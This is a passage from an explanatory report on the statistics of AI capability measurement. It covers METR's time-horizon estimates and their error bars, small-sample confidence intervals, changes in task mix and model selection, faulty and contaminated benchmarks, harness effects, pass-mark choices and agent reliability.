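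The table also shows why it is risky to sort results into significant and insignificant ones. The coefficient is −0.28 for education and −0.25 for community and social service, but only the first counts as significant. The difference between them is 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.21, so these data give no reason to treat the two families differently.

### How METR calculates its error bars

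METR's tasks are also clustered. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 79 families among the 228 tasks. Tasks in the same family resemble one another, so a model that can do one can often do the rest.

METR handles this with a hierarchical bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the order of resampling, which for each model works as follows:

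1. Draw task families at random, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task drawn, draw from the model's attempts.
4. Recalculate the weights, fit the success curve again and record the time horizon.

After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the confidence interval. Each task has a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four single-task families. These weights keep large families from dominating the fit.

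The resulting intervals can be very wide. METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, published in December 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes. The interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so its upper end was more than 11 times its lower end.

### Why only some of the 228 tasks count

A model's estimated horizon depends mainly on tasks that it sometimes completes and sometimes fails. A task that every recent model completes doesn't help distinguish a 10-hour horizon from a 20-hour one. In a logistic fit, the information a task contributes about the position of the curve is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of completing the task. The next table applies this to a hypothetical model with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 2, a realistic value for a single model on METR's tasks.

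| Task length | Expected success rate | Information, relative to a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.7% | 1% |
| 10 minutes | 98% | 7% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 30% |
| 4 hours | 77% | 71% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of the 82 tasks in METR's suite that take under four minutes. These tasks were useful for measuring GPT-4, but they are almost no help in measuring how far beyond eight hours a newer model's time horizon extends.

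METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this by increasing the number of tasks that take humans 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31. The intervals for recent models became considerably narrower, though the added tasks also shifted some of the horizons. But only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer.

Suppose a model completes three of these five tasks. Its observed success rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 88%. If we treat all five as 16-hour tasks and use a slope of 2, the ends of that interval correspond to horizons of about 4 hours and 160 hours. The model's results on shorter tasks would help to rule out the lower horizons, but there are no tasks longer than these five to rule out the higher ones.

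The bootstrap can't make up for this shortage, because it only resamples the existing tasks. If the five long tasks are unusually easy for AI models, every resample will draw its long tasks from those same five, and the interval will be too high. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

### The 14 tasks behind the 2025 headlines

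METR's original suite also had few tasks at the frontier. In late 2025, a critic of METR's chart pointed out that the suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that included the horizons of that year's leading models. One or two more successes could therefore move a horizon noticeably. Descriptions of the tasks were public, so developers could also train for them, even unintentionally.

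The critic's main example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an estimated 50% horizon of 59 minutes although it succeeded on about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long. The estimate was that low because the model failed all six tasks between two and four hours long, most of which were cybersecurity exercises. A model with a true success rate of 30% on such tasks would still fail all six about 12% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a sharp limit at two hours.

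The critic also suspected that the logistic curve was producing the steady exponential trend. A METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, replied that other curves give an exponential trend too. The employee thought the trend arises because the suite's task lengths are spread fairly evenly over a logarithmic scale and the models' overall scores rise at a roughly constant rate. Another participant had estimated the horizons without assuming a logistic curve and found a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals. A third conceded that current measurements are noisy and easy to game, but said that six years of earlier models and similar trends in other datasets also support the trend.

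Noise in one model's time horizon affects the estimated trend much more over a short period than over a long one. At METR's original doubling time of 207 days, the horizon doubles about 10.6 times in six years. If the last model's horizon were wrong by a factor of two, that count would be off by one doubling. A trend based on only the first and last points would then give a doubling time between about 190 and 230 days. The error would affect a line through all the models even less.

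One year contains only about 1.8 doublings, so the same error would give a doubling time anywhere from about 130 to 480 days. The 14 tasks are therefore too few to establish that progress sped up or slowed down in a particular year, though they don't undermine the long-run trend. They are also too few to reliably rank two models released a few months apart, unless the comparison uses the models' results task by task.

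### Why repeated runs add little

METR's six runs per task provide less than six times as much information as a single run would, because runs on the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian measured this on METR's data for 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, with success rates given by the fitted curves, this would have happened in only about 60% of cases.

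The curves predict success from task length alone. But two tasks of the same length may require different methods, and a model that can use only one of those methods will usually complete one task and fail the other, even over repeated attempts.

The design effect formula, with runs as the observations and tasks as the clusters, gives a rough estimate of how much information is lost by repeating runs on the same task. METR reported that tasks near GPT-5's horizon divide into three roughly equal groups: always completed, never completed and mixed. If the success rate on the mixed tasks is 50%, ρ is about 0.67. The design effect for six runs is then 1 + 5 × 0.67, or about 4.3, so six runs on one task provide about as much information as 1.4 runs on separate tasks. Adding more runs on the same task could not raise that figure above 1.5.

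The same number of runs would therefore be much more informative if spread over more tasks. But tasks are expensive, because someone has to write each one and skilled people have to spend hours completing it.

When a report says that a model was tested in "over 1,000 runs", readers need to know how many different tasks those runs covered and how many of the tasks were near the model's limit. Nguyen and Fithian go further and treat the 79 families as the units when calculating intervals for their model comparisons. For a success rate near 50%, 79 independent units give an interval of about ±11 points, compared with ±6.5 points for 228.

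### Three of ten against six of ten

Some tests consist of a single demanding task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack in many steps. Its published counts for one range include 3 completions in 10 attempts and 6 in 10. The second rate is double the first, but with so few attempts the difference could be due to chance.

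Fisher's exact test is suitable for such small counts. It takes the total of 9 completions in 20 attempts as given and calculates how often a random division into two groups of ten would be at least as uneven as 3 and 6, which is 37% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +60 percentage points. These counts alone therefore can't show whether performance improved or stayed the same. Evaluators would need about 40 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%.

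Forty attempts would settle the question only for this range. They are repeated runs on a single task, so they don't measure how the same models would do on a different network.

A model that fails all n attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 3/n. This rule of thumb approximates the 95% upper limit and works best when n is at least 30. For ten attempts, the exact limit is 26%. A change from 0 of 10 to 3 of 10 shows that the model can now complete the task under the test conditions, but its true success rate may have risen by much less than 30 points.

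### Error bars for small samples

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brings much of this reasoning together for language models. It treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger pool of possible questions. It recommends reporting standard errors, allowing for clusters of related questions, comparing models question by question, and calculating in advance how many questions a study needs.

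The usual standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that the resulting intervals are often too narrow for small tests. The three successes in five attempts show how much the method can matter:

| Method | 95% interval for 3 of 5 |
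|---|---|
| Usual formula, p ± 1.96 standard errors | 17% to 103% |
| Wilson interval | 23% to 88% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval | 15% to 95% |

The usual formula for a 95% interval can give an upper limit above 100%. With 5 successes in 5 attempts, its estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to exactly 100%. The Wilson interval avoids both problems by using the standard error implied by each candidate success rate instead of the observed rate. For 5 of 5, it runs from 57% to 100%. The exact interval is wider because it guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true success rate is.

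Newer work by Nguyen and Fithian models the dependence directly. Their model includes a parameter for the correlation between runs on the same task, so that extra runs count for less, and separate terms for tasks and families. It needs the result of every run, which METR makes public. For most other reports, a reader can still use the Wilson formula if the report states the number of tasks, since a success rate of 60% could mean 3 of 5 or 600 of 1,000.

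## Were the tasks, models and test conditions the same?

A reported success rate is an average over tasks, so it can rise even if no model improves. Suppose models complete 70% of short tasks and 40% of long ones, both last year and this year. If the share of short tasks grew from a third to five sixths, the average success rate would rise from 50% to 65%.

| | Short tasks (70% success) | Long tasks (40% success) | Average success rate |
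|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks last year | 1/3 | 2/3 | 50% |
| Share of tasks this year | 5/6 | 1/6 | 65% |

The average rises by 15 points only because the test now contains more easy tasks. Statisticians call this a composition effect. Collecting more data doesn't remove it, and with thousands of tasks the rise would easily pass the usual significance tests.

### Reweighting to one task mix

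The remedy is to apply the same mix of tasks to both dates:

reweighted success rate = sum over groups of (fixed share of the group × success rate in the group)

When both years use the same mix, the success rate does not rise. It is 50% in both years with last year's mix and 65% in both with this year's.

A reader can often estimate the effect of a change in task mix without the full data. If there are two groups of tasks and the success rate in each stays the same, the average changes by the change in one group's share times the gap between the two success rates. Here that is 0.5 × 30 points, or 15 points. If the share of short tasks had grown by only 10 percentage points, the change in mix would account for 3 points.

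How much a change in task length affects success depends on the slope of the success curve. At a slope of 2, typical of a single model on METR's tasks, halving task length would raise success from 50% to 65%. At the MIT survey's July slope, tasks would have to be about a hundred times shorter to produce the same rise. A drift in task length would therefore have little effect on the MIT trend, and the fitted curve holds length fixed in any case.

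If progress is uneven, the gain after reweighting depends on which mix of tasks is used. Suppose success on short tasks rises from 70% to 90% and success on long ones stays at 40%. The gain is then about 7 points with last year's mix and 17 points with this year's. Each gain is correct for its own mix, so a report should state which mix it uses and why.

The method also needs results for each group at both dates. If last year's test had no ten-hour tasks, reweighting can't make up for the missing results. The groups may also be too coarse, since this year's "long" tasks could be easier than last year's tasks of the same length. The best protection is to run old and new models on identical tasks.

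### METR's revised task suite

METR's January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, shows how changing the tasks can affect a real trend. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which increased the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed 53 of the 155 tasks it kept, giving each a new definition, a new human completion time or both. Most of the changed and removed tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work.

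METR then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had earlier values. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed heavily altered software, and some had been far behind the frontier when they came out. The announcement gives both values for these seven models:

| Model | 50% horizon, old suite (minutes) | 50% horizon, new suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
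| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On the new suite, the horizons of both versions of GPT-4 fell and those of all five newer models rose, which makes the trend steeper. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on the old suite and 91-fold on the new one, although the models and release dates are the same.

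The effect on the doubling time depends on the period:

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite. Both fits use the old values for these models, which are at the early end of the line and help determine its slope. For models since 2023, METR describes progress on the new suite as 20% more rapid. More exactly, the doubling time is about 20% shorter, so there are about 26% more doublings per year.

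METR concludes that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition" and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The new doubling time since 2023 is within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR points out that this interval allows for a completely new set of tasks. Because the two suites share most of their tasks, a shift of this size is more notable than it would be if all the tasks were new.

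Most of the difference between METR's earlier doubling time of seven months and its revised figure of 89 days comes from starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2019. The old task suite already gave 109 days for models since 2024, and the new tasks account for the further drop to 89. Some readers took the revision as news about AI itself. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a 2026 forum post, called the faster estimates of progress the most relevant part of the update. But tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 110 days, which is almost the same as the old suite's figure.

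Combining values from the two suites is a worse mistake. From o3 to GPT-5, the horizon grew by 47% on the old suite and by 77% on the new one. Someone who takes o3's value from an old chart and GPT-5's from a new one gets growth of 128%. When a series is revised partway through, models measured both before and after the revision show whether the tasks caused a jump, because a difference between two values for the same model isn't progress.

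METR's *February 2026 progress report* already called the enlarged suite nearly saturated, meaning that the best models complete most of its tasks. A benchmark meant to track the best models has to keep changing, so any long series of results will contain several such joins between versions.

### Different kinds of work

Tasks differ in field as well as length. METR applied its method to benchmarks from other fields in *How does time horizon vary across domains?* (2025). Mertens and colleagues quote doubling times from it that are mostly between two and six months, so the pace was broadly similar across fields. But the time horizons themselves differed by a factor of 40 to 100 between software and visual computer use. In a later note on the measure's limits, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

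When gaps are this wide, an average over several domains depends heavily on the mix of tasks. For example, a model might have a two-hour horizon on software and a two-minute horizon on visual computer use, a 60-fold gap. At a slope of 2, it would complete about 65% of one-hour software tasks and 5% of one-hour computer-use tasks. If a quarter of the one-hour tasks in a suite were computer use and the rest were software, its average would be 50%. Dropping the computer-use tasks would raise the average to 65%.

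The choice of tasks can also bias a trend even when the mix stays the same. METR says in the same note that it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. If the developers guess well, these are the tasks on which models are about to improve. METR also notes that AI companies can train models on any kind of task that a program can grade. Models may therefore improve faster on such tasks than on other work, even if none was trained on the test itself.

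Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic scoring favors clear-cut tasks over the messy ones in real jobs. Naam cites OpenAI's data on its own use of AI, in which the 80% horizon on real research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. This is a useful warning against applying METR's horizons to ordinary work. But data from daily use can also mislead, because people give models harder jobs as the models improve, so the success rate can stay flat while ability rises. To separate changes in ability from changes in the jobs, an analyst would need to give old and new models the same sample of jobs.

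METR's November update changed the mix of tasks again, and some of the new tasks call for judgment. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Adding tasks like these to a pooled average would lower it even if no model had become worse. Results for judgment tasks are more informative when reported separately from coding results.

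### Which models stand for each date

A trend in AI capabilities is also an average over models, so changing which models are included can shift it. In the MIT survey, every date draws on the same pool of tasks, but three models represent the second quarter of 2024 and nine the third quarter of 2025. The nine are Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3 and o4-mini. An appendix lists ten because it counts GPT-5 in "thinking" mode as a separate model.

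The list for 2024-Q2 (Claude Opus 3, GPT-4 and Qwen 2 72B) omits two strong models released that quarter. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but it appears on the study's frontier only in the fourth quarter, perhaps because the study used a later version. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, but it isn't among the 41 models.

If strong models are missing from the start of a series, the later rise looks larger. Suppose the three listed models average 56%, the fitted value for 3.5-hour tasks, and the two missing ones would have scored 62%. The average of all five is then 58%, and the fitted rise to 67% shrinks from 11 points to about 9. The 62% is invented, but the example shows how much the result can depend on which models are included when a quarter has only three.

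At the other end, the longer list probably makes the rise look smaller. It includes GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are smaller, cheaper models that most users would not call the best of their time. A list of nine models that goes further down the ranking has a lower average than the top three.

The stricter definition of the frontier gave a similar trend, but the models in its first and last quarters differ more in size than they do in the original list. Its only model for 2024-Q2, Qwen 2 72B, is in the study's "small" group of models with at most 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Both of its models for 2025-Q3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are in the "large" group.

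### How much is model size?

Mertens and colleagues use a regression on all 41 models to compare 2025 releases with older ones. In the July revision, the log-odds of success are 0.36 higher for the 2025 models, or 0.25 higher when the regression includes model size. At a success rate of 60%, including size lowers the estimated gain from about 9 percentage points to 6.

The March version shows the same pattern. The apparent gain from newer models falls from 0.31 to 0.21 because more of them are large: 14 of the 25 models from 2025 (56%), compared with 6 of the 16 older ones (38%). In the March regression, a large model's log-odds are 0.54 higher. Multiplying that by the difference in shares gives 0.10, which is the whole fall. About a third of the apparent gain therefore came from testing a higher proportion of large models.

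The March coefficients apply to one-minute tasks, because the regression lets the effects of size and release year vary with task length. On 3.5-hour tasks, where size matters less, the gain falls by only about a fifth, from 0.32 to 0.26.

The correction is even smaller for the frontier trend. Two of the three models for 2024-Q2 are large, as are seven of the nine for 2025-Q3. At 3.5 hours, large models have an estimated advantage of 0.31 in log-odds, so the change in shares adds about 0.03, which is less than one percentage point. Under the stricter definition, the trend goes from one small model to two large ones, which would add the full 0.31, or roughly 7 points.

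Whether to correct for model size depends on the claim. A researcher asking whether newer training methods produce better models at a given size should correct for it, but an employer who wants to know what the best available model can do has no reason to. Developers often don't publish model sizes, so the study relies partly on estimates.

### Who had answered the survey by March

The March sample was not yet representative of the occupations that the MIT survey will cover. Its median wage was $29, compared with $33 for the full target, and its occupations required slightly less experience. It had too many white-collar jobs and too few that require a postgraduate degree.

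An excess of easy occupations would affect the trend less than the level. The same workers rated the older and newer models, so the excess would raise both the 50% and the 65%. It could still distort the trend if models improve faster in some occupations than in others.

The March preprint gives the number of ratings and the success rate for each of 22 job families, so we can check how much the average success rate depends on the mix of jobs. Office and administrative support has 1,865 ratings, while installation and repair has 120. The average is 60% when families are weighted by their number of ratings and 62% when they are weighted equally. Equal weights don't match the true mix of jobs in the US economy, but the average barely changes even though they are very different from the sample's weights.

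Mertens and colleagues suspect that occupations that are hard to survey are also hard to automate, which would make AI look too capable in their sample. Success rates by job family don't show this pattern. Several families with few ratings have high rates, including installation and repair (73%), construction (71%) and transportation (71%), although legal work, which also has few ratings, has the lowest (47%). The high rates apply only to the text-based parts of manual jobs. The suspicion could also still be right within families, if the occupations missing from the sample are the ones that are harder to automate.

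### The order of the answers

Workers saw the five answers in a fixed order until February 2026 and in a random order from then on. In the July data, the slope of the success curve is 0.36 with a fixed order and 0.24 with a random order. With the July trend of 0.411 a year, those slopes would give doubling times of 3.2 and 2.1 months.

The difference in slopes could come from chance or from a different mix of workers and occupations in the later ratings, rather than from the order. In March, the slopes were 0.34 and 0.22, a gap of 1.7 standard errors, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Success rates near the middle of the data barely differ. On 3.5-hour tasks, the March fits give 59% with a fixed order and 61% with a random one.

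A fixed order could distort the trend more. Workers may grade the first answer more generously, or become stricter after seeing a good one. If older models usually appear in the same position, the effect of position gets mixed up with the effect of age. This could have happened here if the order followed the groups the researchers used to sample models. There were five groups, one of them for "old" models, and each worker rated five answers.

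Mertens and colleagues estimated how ratings varied with position, adjusted the fixed-order ratings for it and got nearly the same slope in March (0.305 instead of 0.311). That resolves the question about task length. The corresponding test for the trend is to estimate the yearly gain from the randomized ratings alone and compare it with the gain in the other ratings.

### Faulty and leaked tasks

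Broken tasks can make a measured success rate misleading even if the task suite stays the same. Usually the answer key is wrong or the test program rejects correct solutions. Suppose a model solves 65% of sound tasks, but 23% of the suite is broken. Its measured success rate is 0.65 × 0.77, or about 50%. Once the developers repair the broken tasks, the same model scores 65%.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which models fix problems in real software projects, had such faults. OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and concluded that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed (27.6% of the set). At least 59.4% of those problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

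OpenAI checked the problems where faults were most likely, so the 59% fault rate applies only to those. The percentages imply 82 faulty problems in the full set of 500, or 16%. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would score about 84%.

A ceiling like this hides progress near the top. A rise from 75% to 80% on the whole set would mean a rise from about 90% to 96% on the sound problems, which would cut the failure rate on those problems by more than half. The sign of a ceiling is that successive models level off below 100% and keep failing the same tasks.

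The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. This is called contamination, and it pushes a trend in the other direction. A newer model's training data are more likely to include problems that have been public for years, so its score can rise through memory alone. One sign of contamination is a higher score on old public problems than on new ones of equal difficulty. Another is a solution that contains details of the official answer that the model could not have worked out from the problem. On SWE-bench Verified, success on a problem whose tests reject most correct solutions is also a little suspicious.

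Correcting a benchmark can also make its earlier and later scores hard to compare. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its most difficult part. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the version corrected in June 2026, which has 43 problems instead of the original 50. It followed an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%, and in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

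The two scores are not strictly comparable, but a rough calculation shows that the correction can't explain the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were impossible to pass, the early score of 5% would correspond to about 9% on the sound ones. If GPT-6 Astra had also failed seven more problems, enough to bring the set back to 50, its score would still be 84%. Both assumptions were chosen to shrink the rise, but it is still about 75 points. The same adjustments would have eliminated a rise of 15 points.

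### The software around the model

The last condition to compare is the harness. In January 2026, METR switched from Vivaria, its own harness, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To check whether the switch affected the results, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both.

| Model | 50% horizon in Vivaria (minutes) | 50% horizon in Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
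| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

The confidence intervals overlap widely, but part of their width comes from uncertainty about the choice of tasks, and both columns use the same tasks. METR therefore compared the scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, which METR takes as reasonable evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the harness or its prompts. On the new suite, three models had almost the same horizons in both harnesses (116 and 119 minutes for o3), so the harness explains little of the change in METR's trend.

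The choice of harness can matter far more. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores that the ARC Prize Foundation gave the model on the same day in September. The foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information a model has in view as it works.

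The same model got both scores, so the 37-point difference cannot be progress. A company deciding whether to use the model may care most about the 99.9%, which shows what the model can do with software made for it. For comparisons with other models, the foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure.

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. A chart that goes from that score to 62.7% shows a rise of about 33 points. A chart that goes to 99.9% shows a rise of about 70 points, but more than half of that is due to the second harness. Claude Opus 5 might also have scored higher with a harness designed by Anthropic, so no July score is fairly comparable to the 99.9%.

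Identical test conditions may not affect all models equally. The MIT survey used one prompt for every model and asked for the whole answer in HTML. If older or smaller models made more formatting errors, they may have lost points for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their work. Rerunning a few old and new models with a plain-text prompt would show whether the gap depends on the format.

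## What counted as success, and how was task length measured?

A success rate counts each answer as a pass or a fail, so it depends on where the researchers set the pass mark. Mertens and colleagues set it at 7, the lowest rating for an answer that a manager could use without edits. In the July data, 60% of answers pass. The success rate would be 49.7% if a pass required an 8, the rating for work about as good as an average worker's, and 27% if it required a 9.

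### What one point on the rating scale changes

The March preprint gives a separate success curve for each pass mark, fitted to all 41 models. In the table, t is the task length in minutes.

| Pass mark | Log-odds of success | Success on 3.5-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 1.09 − 0.31 · log10(t) | 59% | about 55 hours |
| 8 or more | 0.62 − 0.30 · log10(t) | 48% | about 2 hours |
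| 9 | −0.56 − 0.23 · log10(t) | 25% | under a second |

Raising the pass mark from 7 to 8 lowers the success rate by 11 percentage points but makes the horizon almost 30 times shorter. For the frontier models of 2024-Q2, Mertens and colleagues report that the horizon fell from three hours to nine minutes. The true drop may be larger, since their pooled coefficients give 16 hours rather than three at a pass mark of 7.

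Raising the pass mark from 7 to 8 also lowers success by about as much as the whole claimed rise. On 3.5-hour tasks, it lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.45, while 15 months of progress in the March fit raises them by 0.46. If the shift is the same for frontier models, those from the middle of 2025 Q3 succeed about 57% of the time at a pass mark of 8, close to the 56% that models from the middle of 2024 Q2 reach at a pass mark of 7.

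The right pass mark depends on the claim. A pass mark of 7 is enough to claim that an answer is usable as delivered, but a report needs the success rate at a pass mark of 8 to claim that AI does the work as well as people do. The forecast of 80% to 95% success by 2029 uses a pass mark of 7.

### Trends at each pass mark

Mertens and colleagues describe progress as even faster at the stricter pass marks, but whether it is depends on the unit used to measure it. The first two columns of figures below compare models from 2025 with older ones on 3.5-hour tasks, using the July regressions on all 41 models. The last two columns are the study's own figures for frontier models.

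| Pass mark | Gain in log-odds | Approximate gain in success rate | Doubling time of the horizon | Halving time of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 0.37 | 9 points | 2.7 months | 2.2–2.8 years |
| 8 or more | 0.37 | 9 points | 2.4 months | 2.3–3.1 years |
| 9 | 0.44 | 9 points | 1.6 months | 3.2–4.5 years |

Progress in percentage points is about the same at all three pass marks. At a pass mark of 9, progress looks fastest when measured by doubling time, partly because the success curve is flattest there, but slowest when measured by halving time, because success is still rare.

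### How a pass mark can turn steady progress into a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argues that some apparently sudden gains in ability come from the way researchers score the answers. For example, suppose the average rating rises by half a point every year, ratings follow a bell curve around that average, and the pass mark is 7.

| Year | Average rating | Success rate if ratings vary little (standard deviation 0.5) | Success rate if ratings vary widely (standard deviation 2) |
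|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 2% | 31% |
| 2 | 6.5 | 16% | 40% |
| 3 | 7.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 7.5 | 84% | 60% |
| 5 | 8.0 | 98% | 69% |

Quality improves at the same steady pace in both columns. If the ratings vary little, almost all the answers cross the pass mark within a few years, like a crashing wave, but if they vary widely, the success rate rises gradually, like a tide. The standard deviation in the March survey was 1.95, so the gradual rise in its success rate is partly due to the spread in ratings. Some of that spread comes from the workers' different standards, which have nothing to do with the models.

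Tasks with many steps can produce a jump too. If a task has 20 steps and a single mistake fails it, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% to 99% raises the success rate on the whole task from 12% to 36% to 82%.

A checker can guard against this by asking for the average score at each date as well as the share above the pass mark. The average in the March data was 6.88, just below the pass mark, so small changes in quality move many answers across it.

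### Always solved, or solved some of the time

A success rate of 65% can come from a model that solves 65% of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, or from one that has a 65% chance of solving each task on each attempt.

| | 65% of tasks always solved | Every task solved 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 65% | 65% |
| At least one success in eight attempts | 65% | over 99.9% |
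| Eight successes in eight attempts | 65% | 3% |

The first model is useful to someone who learns which tasks to give it. The second is useful when answers are easy to check, because the user can run it again until it succeeds, but it would be a poor choice for daily unattended work. The MIT survey has no repeated runs, so its results don't distinguish between these cases.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the difference directly. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents, meaning that the models could use tools and take actions. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and reasoning in several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers kept only the 26 of its 50 tasks that an earlier check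 had found free of errors. Each model attempted each task five times. For a task that a model solves with frequency p, their measure is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks

This score equals 1 if each task has the same result on all its runs, and 0 if each task succeeds on half its runs. The two models in the table would score 1 and 0.09.

Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models. They also combined consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. Robustness is how well performance holds up under changes such as a reworded instruction or a failing tool, and predictability is how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of releases, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, although accuracy improved substantially.

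This is good evidence that a higher success rate doesn't guarantee dependable behavior, but some features of the scores complicate the comparison. Most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, which left little room for improvement. Consistency also depends on accuracy. A model that fails every task every time gets a perfect consistency score of 1, which may help explain why smaller models often scored as high as larger ones or higher. A model with a 90% success rate can't score below 0.64. Using only five runs also overstates consistency. A model with a 65% chance of success on every task would score 0.27 on average instead of 0.09, because a short series of runs often gives the same result every time by chance.

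The results may not carry over to other tasks either. About two thirds of METR's tasks near GPT-5's time horizon had the same result on every run, so outcome consistency there was at least 0.67. To know which kind of 65% a report describes, a reader needs repeated runs on that report's own tasks.

### Horizons at 50%, 80% and 99%

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simple rule for how much the time horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. In this model, an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a human would need. The success rate then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

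success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task length and h the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. A model with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work without a fatal mistake. The horizon at any success rate p follows directly:

horizon at p = h · ln(p)/ln(0.5)

At 80%, the ratio of the logarithms is 0.322, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The next table compares this rule with a logistic curve of slope 2, a typical value for a single model on METR's tasks. Both have a 50% horizon of one hour.

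| Required success rate | Horizon, constant failure rate | Horizon, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 18 seconds |

METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80% success, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considers this close enough to his value of 0.322, given the noise in the data. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. These ratios are consistently below Ord's value, although they come from logistic fits and partly reflect the shape of that curve.

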